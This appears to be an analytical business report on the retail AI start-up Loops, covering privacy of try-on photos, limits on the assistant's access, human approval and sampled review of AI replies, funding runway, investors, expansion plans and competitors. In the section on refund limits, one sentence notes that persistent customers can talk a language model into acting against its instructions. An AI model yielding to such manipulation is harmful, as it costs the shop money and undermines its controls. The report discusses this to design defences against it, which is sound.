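The GDPR gives stronger protection to biometric data, but a photograph counts as biometric only if software processes it in a way that can identify the person, for instance by measuring the face. Data that reveal ethnic origin or religious belief, which could include a picture of a woman in a headscarf, also get stronger protection under the GDPR, and Shopify's terms class such information as sensitive.

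The safest design would delete the photograph as soon as the try-on picture is ready and never use either for training. Shoppers could also crop out their faces, since the software needs the body to show a dress. The shop would lose some convenience because returning customers would have to upload a new photograph. It would also need a rule about photographs of children and of other people, who haven't consented.

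### Limits and their cost

Read-only access is the strongest limit. An assistant that can read orders but not change them may still state the wrong returns policy, but it can't issue a refund. Under this limit, staff have to make every change themselves, and enrichment software can't write to the catalogue.

A Shopify shop may not be able to choose how much access Loops gets. In its guide to connecting AI tools, Shopify warns that a shop can't reduce a tool's access after approval without uninstalling it. A larger retailer could ask Loops for a custom app with fewer permissions, since Shopify's terms allow a developer to build an app for a single business.

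Human approval of refunds and discounts takes little staff time. Loops's largest listed plan covers 5,000 AI replies a month. If 2% of them propose a refund or discount and each takes three minutes to check, staff would spend five hours a month on approvals. The delay is a bigger problem. Staff who work from 9am to 6pm on weekdays cover only 27% of the week, and a request made on Friday evening could wait 63 hours.

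A shop can shorten the wait by letting the assistant approve small refunds. With a limit of $20 per refund and 50 refunds a day, the shop could lose at most $1,000 a day. For discounts, the assistant could choose only from codes that staff have already created. The shop's own software should enforce these limits, because a persistent customer can sometimes get a language model to act against its instructions.

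The CMA also advises businesses to have experienced people review AI conversations regularly. Reading all 5,000 replies at 20 seconds each would take about 28 hours. Reading a random sample of 250 at a minute each would take just over four hours. If 1% of replies contain a given mistake, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰), but if only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 22%. Staff should therefore check replies about refunds, prices and allergens more often than the rest.

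To investigate a complaint, the shop needs a log of the question, the answer, the records the assistant used and any action it took. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, but a shop shouldn't have to rely on the customer's copy. Logs contain personal data, so the shop has to set a date for deleting them. Glood.ai states in *GDPR Compliance* that it keeps browsing data for 365 days and order data for as long as the retailer's contract lasts. A retailer could ask Loops for its retention periods, and should export its logs before uninstalling the app, because a customer may complain after Loops has deleted its copy.

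## What can $3.5 million pay for, and who is Loops up against?

A retailer that relies on Loops needs the company to stay funded. If each employee costs about $100,000 a year, the $3.5 million would pay Loops's current staff for about two years. In that time, Loops wants to enter Japan, win more customers and compete with much larger suppliers.

### The size of the business

Loops has 21 employees and more than 70 customers and pilots, according to its a16z speedrun profile, where chief executive Ari Nazir also claims more than $500,000 in annual recurring revenue (ARR). The ARR figure is probably the oldest, because it also appears on a16z speedrun's page about chief technology officer Yusuf Bahadır, which lists only 12 employees. ARR may have grown since then, but if it had doubled, Loops would have had good reason to announce that with the October round.

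The combined count of customers and pilots makes it impossible to work out how much a typical customer pays. If ARR is $500,000 and the total is 70, the average could be any of these:

| Paying customers among the 70 | Average ARR per paying customer |
|---|---|
| 20 | $25,000 |
| 35 | $14,300 |
| 50 | $10,000 |
| 70 | $7,100 |

The 64% pilot conversion rate doesn't show how many of the 70 are still on trial. An average could also hide big differences in what each one pays. If three large chains paid $100,000 each, the other 67 would pay about $3,000 each, and losing one of those chains would cost Loops a fifth of its ARR.

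Loops's only public prices are on its app's page in the Shopify store. The $25 plan includes 500 AI replies a month, the $120 plan 1,000 and the $200 plan 5,000. The $120 plan is the most expensive per reply, at 12 cents, against 5 cents on the $25 plan and 4 cents on the $200 plan. Buyers of the $120 plan pay mainly for extra user accounts, a more advanced report and the option to remove Loops's label from the chat window.

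These plans can't account for most of the ARR. Even if all 70 customers and pilots paid $200 a month, they would bring in only $168,000 a year. Reaching $500,000 would take 209 shops on the top plan, and the app, launched on 1 January 2026, has no reviews. Most of the ARR therefore probably comes from contracts Loops negotiates directly with larger retailers.

Retailers may be paying Loops a lot for what they get. According to a16z speedrun, Loops's software has contributed to more than $10 million in sales. If that undated total covers about a year, the $500,000 retailers pay in fees comes to around 5 cents per dollar of those sales. But if only about $0.9 million of the sales were new, as with a 10% rise in shoppers' spending, the fees would equal more than half of the added sales. Few shops have profit margins high enough to cover that, so Loops would also need to save them money on customer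 service.

### How long the money could last

The time before a start-up runs out of money is its runway. In months, it is:

runway = 12 × cash / (yearly costs − yearly revenue)

At $100,000 per employee, 21 people cost $2.1 million a year. With no revenue, $3.5 million would last 20 months. With $500,000 a year from customers, Loops would lose $1.6 million a year, and the money would last about 26 months. Hiring shortens both periods:

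| Employees | Yearly staff cost | Runway with no revenue | Runway with $500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | $2.1 million | 20 months | 26 months |
| 26 | $2.6 million | 16 months | 20 months |
| 30 | $3.0 million | 14 months | 17 months |
| 40 | $4.0 million | 10.5 months | 12 months |

Loops is unlikely to hire everyone at once. If it added one person a month and revenue stayed the same, the money would run out in the 17th month, when Loops would have 38 employees.

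The cost per employee matters even more. An engineer in San Francisco can cost well over $100,000 a year, while one in Istanbul usually costs much less. With $500,000 in yearly revenue, the round could fund the current team for about 16 months at an average of $150,000 per employee a year, or 43 months at $70,000. Loops hasn't published how many of its staff work in each city.

These estimates leave out computing, offices, travel, advertising and lawyers. Computing alone might not change them much, since a million AI replies a month at one cent each would cost $120,000 a year and shorten the 26 months to about 24. Virtual try-on could be more expensive, because generating an image usually takes more computing than a short text reply.

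Loops's cash balance is uncertain too. If the $3.5 million includes a $1 million cheque from December 2025, the new money would last about 19 months instead of 26. The company may also have money left from earlier rounds.

Winning customers doesn't automatically extend the runway, because Loops's staff help retailers set up and improve the software. If Loops doubled its customers, revenue and staff, it would have 42 employees, annual costs of $4.2 million and annual revenue of $1 million, and its money would last only 13 months. To benefit from growth, Loops has to charge more per customer or spend less staff time on each one. Loops claimed in a December 2025 Business Wire release that brands can go live in under seven days. If that holds for large retailers, a small team could serve many more of them.

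### An ordinary seed round in an unusual market

Loops's round is about average for 2026. Carta, which makes software that start-ups use to record who owns their shares, analysed more than 1,000 funding rounds at software companies and found a median seed round of $4.1 million (Walker, 2026, *Carta Data LinkedIn*). *Venture Monitor*, a report by the data company PitchBook and the US venture capital association, gives a median of $3.0 million for the first half of the year, down from $3.5 million in 2025 (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026). Carta's sample covers only software companies and excludes small top-up rounds, which may explain some of the gap.

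Seed investors in Walker's data bought a median of 18% of the company. If Loops sold the same share, its round valued it at about $19.4 million, below the median seed valuation of $24.3 million. The top 5% of seed rounds in the second quarter of 2026 valued companies at $200.4 million or more.

The AI boom helps Loops less than its size suggests. AI companies received 86% of US venture money in the first half of 2026, according to Stanford and colleagues, but rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of all the money invested. Investors also became more cautious about some software start-ups. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) found that valuations of early-stage subscription software companies softened in the first quarter, and suggested that capable AI could disrupt such businesses.

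Loops will probably need a Series A, the larger round that usually follows a seed round, unless its revenue grows more than fourfold, enough to cover its current staff costs. The median software Series A in Walker's data was $14.4 million, which could pay 21 people $100,000 a year each for almost seven years, but investors would expect Loops to spend the money much faster on growth.

Few start-ups get that far. In *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren't getting more chances*, Chittum (2026) reports that more money isn't giving more founders a chance. Walker likewise found fewer early-stage rounds at higher valuations. Stanford and colleagues estimate that a record 10,000-plus US companies could raise their first venture round in 2026, and many of them will later compete for the same Series A money.

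Walker also discusses an investor who turned down a company with $1.5 million in ARR that was heading for $5 million the next year. The investor wrote that this was no longer enough for a Series A, then deleted the post after criticism. Other funds may ask for less, but Loops's last published figure was $500,000. To reach $1.5 million in 18 months, it would have to grow by about 6.3% a month.

Eighteen months is a realistic deadline, since raising a round can take half a year and a company that is almost out of money has little bargaining power. *What Seed Looks Like Now*, by CED, a North Carolina organisation that supports entrepreneurs, advises founders to plan for a credible path to supporting themselves within 24 to 30 months. Loops might manage that with its present team, but it would be much harder with 30 or 40 employees unless revenue grew too.

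### What each investor brings and wants

a16z speedrun offers more than money. Its site has a demo day, where founders present to investors, and a private area where investors can contact them directly. This could be useful when Loops seeks a Series A. In 2025 the programme's usual offer was $500,000 for 10% of a company, and up to $500,000 more if the company raised another round within 18 months. Loops may have had different terms. But an arrangement like this would explain why the programme backed it in both December 2025 and October 2026.

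In Salivio's report, Fareed Mosavat, the programme's investment partner, said his main reason for investing was that the link between better AI and business value is "unusually clear" in commerce. This is reasonable, because a shop can count purchases within hours, while a company that uses AI to write internal reports may never know what they were worth. Loops hasn't yet made full use of this advantage, since its best-known sales figure, from A101, doesn't come from a randomised test.

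Mosavat also expects the AI platforms that last to be those that work reliably inside real businesses. That favours a company that helps retailers set up its software, but it also means Loops has to pay for that help as it grows.

NTT Docomo has a more specific interest. Its wholly owned investment arm, NTT DOCOMO Ventures, has offices in Tokyo and Silicon Valley, and the arm's *Company Overview* describes investment and joint business development as closely coordinated. In January 2026 it set up a new fund of 15 billion yen, roughly $100 million. It plans to explore possible areas of cooperation with Loops, Küstür reports, but this is well short of a contract, and Loops can't count on Docomo as a customer or a sales partner.

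An earlier deal shows what cooperation could look like. When the group invested in FEZ, a Japanese retail data company, in 2023, Docomo signed a business alliance with it. At the time, FEZ worked with about 340 brands and 9,460 shops, mostly drugstores, according to NTT DOCOMO Ventures. It also had purchase data linked to about 100 million customer IDs. Loops would bring software but few or no Japanese customers, so it needs Docomo's contacts more than FEZ did.

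Connecticut Innovations invests to create companies and jobs in Connecticut as well as to make a return, and it usually backs businesses that are in the state or willing to build a presence there. The October coverage doesn't mention a Connecticut office. If Loops promised to open one, some of the money will go to an office far from both Istanbul and Japan.

Alumni Ventures pools money from individual investors, many of them graduates of particular universities. It usually invests on terms another investor has negotiated, so it probably didn't lead this round. Monday Capital had already invested in 2025 and should know more about Loops's performance than the new investors do, so its decision to invest again is a mildly good sign. But existing investors also have a reason to keep a company going, because their first investment loses its value if the company fails.

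### Japan, then Europe and Southeast Asia

Gün reports that Loops will enter Japan first and then expand in Europe and Southeast Asia. Zorluoğlu also told her that the company is already working on AI applications for financial services and energy. That is a lot of work for a company of 21 people. Loops doesn't seem to have announced a Japanese customer, partner or office by early December 2026.

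Much of the core software should work in Japan. A language model can read a Japanese product record, an embedding model trained on several languages can match it to a request, and facts about products, such as linen being breathable, are true in any country. Loops would still have to test its answers with Japanese speakers, because polite forms matter a great deal in Japanese customer service and a correct answer can still offend the customer with its tone.

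The connections to other software are harder to reuse abroad. The Shopify page lists the Turkish shop platforms Akinon and Ideasoft and the marketplace Trendyol. These helped Loops at home but are of little use in Japan, where many retailers sell through Rakuten and customers are more likely to use the messaging app LINE than WhatsApp. Shopify and WooCommerce also operate in Japan, so Loops could start with shops that use them. Large chains often have their own systems, which would take more work to connect.

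Loops also needs people who can sell to Japanese retailers and support them afterwards. Tokyo is six hours ahead of Istanbul, so staff in Türkiye would miss most of the Japanese morning unless they started very early. If Loops hired five people for Japan at $100,000 each, its runway with $500,000 in revenue would fall from 26 months to 20. The five would have to bring in $500,000 a year to cover their own cost, as much as the company's last published ARR.

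Docomo could shorten this work by introducing Loops to retailers. Without that help, Japan seems an odd first choice for a small company with no obvious presence there. Europe would be easier in some ways because, according to the Business Wire release, Loops already had customers there in December 2025. Southeast Asia would require several languages, including Thai and Indonesian, and connections to marketplaces such as Shopee and Lazada.

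Finance and energy differ more from retail. A bank may sell only a few dozen products, so it has less need for a search engine that can find one dress among 20,000 items. Neither industry needs virtual try-on. The assistant, the document search and the handover to staff could carry over, but a wrong answer about a loan can do more harm than one about a dress, and financial advice has its own rules. Salivio notes that these industries may need specialist systems. Work on them now would take engineers away from a retail product that is still unproven.

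### Rivals that already sell search and service

Loops competes with a different group of companies in almost every part of its business:

| Type of rival | Examples | Where it overlaps with Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Search suppliers | Bloomreach, Algolia, Constructor, Wawlabs | Search and shopping advice |
| Customer service suppliers | Sierra, Zendesk, Gorgias | Questions about orders, delivery and returns |
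| Shop platforms | Shopify | Built-in tools and apps for its shops |
| New retail AI firms | Thri5, Marklo | Retailers' budgets, and the promise of one shared view |
| General assistants | ChatGPT, Google's Gemini | Product discovery before the shopper reaches a shop |

Nazir says that Loops offers an "end-to-end platform", while others are "fragmented" and provide simple chatbots. His description of competitors fits some of them, but not Bloomreach, whose pitch is very close to Loops's. Bloomreach's *Loomi*, a page about the company's shopping agent, describes an assistant that asks clarifying questions, compares products and guides shoppers to a purchase. It also promises that conversations will improve search and search data will improve conversations, which is almost the same claim Loops makes.

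Bloomreach has worked on AI for commerce for more than 15 years and says it handles over 250 million searches a day. Even if the real number were a tenth of that, it would have far more data on what shoppers search for and buy than Loops is likely to have.

Loops may be able to stand out through the range of tasks it covers. Bloomreach describes its agent as a tool for selling rather than for reducing customer service work, while Loops offers tools for both, along with product enrichment and virtual try-on. A retailer that wants one supplier for all these tasks may therefore choose Loops, but one that mainly wants better search has less reason to and can compare several specialists.

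Loops is more likely to have an advantage in Türkiye. It already works with local platforms and well-known customers there, and its staff can presumably support them in Turkish. A large foreign supplier may not give a medium-sized Turkish shop the same attention. But Wawlabs offers AI search in the same market and has also worked with A101, so Loops can't rely on local knowledge alone.

### Shopify and other start-ups

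Shopify is both a sales channel for Loops and a possible competitor. Its app store lets Loops reach small retailers without a sales visit, but next to the Loops app it lists a free "AI sales associate" with 5,815 reviews and an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. A shop owner who has never heard of Loops has little reason to pay $25 a month before trying the free app.

Shopify could also build more of these functions into its own software. It already has the catalogue, the orders and the checkout, so it wouldn't need to ask a shop for access. Loops would still have customers on other platforms, and it could offer them the same system across several sales channels. It would probably be more likely to lose the small shops on its $25 plan than its larger customers.

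Thri5, a Canadian start-up, raised $5.4 million in September 2026 and planned to double its staff of ten within a year, according to *Thri5 raises $5.4 million USD to expand AI platform for retail businesses* (Cole, 2026). It raised $540,000 per employee, compared with about $167,000 at Loops. Thri5's software looks for problems in how a retailer carries out its plans, and doesn't help shoppers search. The company reported a 3% rise in sales after a nine-week pilot at the food retailer Wild Fork Foods, but the report doesn't mention a control group. A retailer could use both products, though Thri5 may compete with Loops for the same budget.

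Marklo resembles Loops more in its argument than in its product. It raised $5 million for software that plans marketing campaigns for Shopify brands (Bacudo, 2026, *Marklo raises USD $5 million for Shopify marketing platform*). Its founder, Jessica Herrin, complains that each AI tool "only sees its own corner of the business". Zorluoğlu similarly complains about products that understand only one part of the customer.

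Marklo combines sales, stock and past campaigns, while Loops combines product records, searches and conversations. Both companies promise a complete picture, which is awkward for them because a retailer that buys both systems still has to connect them. Marklo's customers include the luggage brand Away, whose head of retention marketing said Away had lacked one place for its campaigns, stock and sales data. Marketing is outside Loops's main functions, so Loops and Marklo could become partners, but they could also become rivals if each keeps adding functions.

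### When the shopper starts in ChatGPT

General-purpose AI assistants may change the market more than any of these companies will. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting US shoppers buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. In January 2026, Google announced checkout within its AI search and its Gemini assistant, as well as a common standard for such purchases that it had developed with companies including Shopify and Walmart.

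Loops benefits as these services get shoppers used to describing what they want in everyday language. The company told Ingham that shoppers talk to its software as they would to a friend or to ChatGPT. People who have learned to ask for "something light to wear to a beach wedding" will find an old keyword search frustrating, and their complaints give retailers a reason to replace it.

But a shopper who asks ChatGPT first may never use the shop's own search. If ChatGPT sends her straight to the page for a dress, Loops can't improve her search and may not get to chat with her. If she pays inside ChatGPT, she won't see the shop's chat window or virtual try-on. This could reduce Loops's income as well as its usefulness, because its Shopify plans limit the number of AI replies, and a shop with fewer conversations can choose a cheaper plan.

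Product enrichment is the part of Loops that could gain from general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. These assistants also need product details, such as whether a dress is linen, sleeveless and available in medium, and Loops's tool rewrites product records for AI systems as well as for people. A retailer might pay Loops to make its products easier for the assistants to find. But suppliers of catalogue software can offer the same service, and language models are getting better at filling in missing details themselves.

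Customer service is also relatively safe from general assistants, which can't track a customer's parcel or approve a refund unless the retailer gives them access. Loops's assistant may already have that access, and it can follow the shop's rules on discounts and returns. Retailers also have a reason to prefer an assistant that works for them, since ChatGPT may recommend a competitor's products.

Loops's Turkish customers may have more time to adapt, because assistants' checkout services began in the US. Loops could use that time to build up enrichment and customer service, which shops will need wherever the purchase begins. But its published examples still centre on search and shopping advice, the functions that general assistants can most easily take over.
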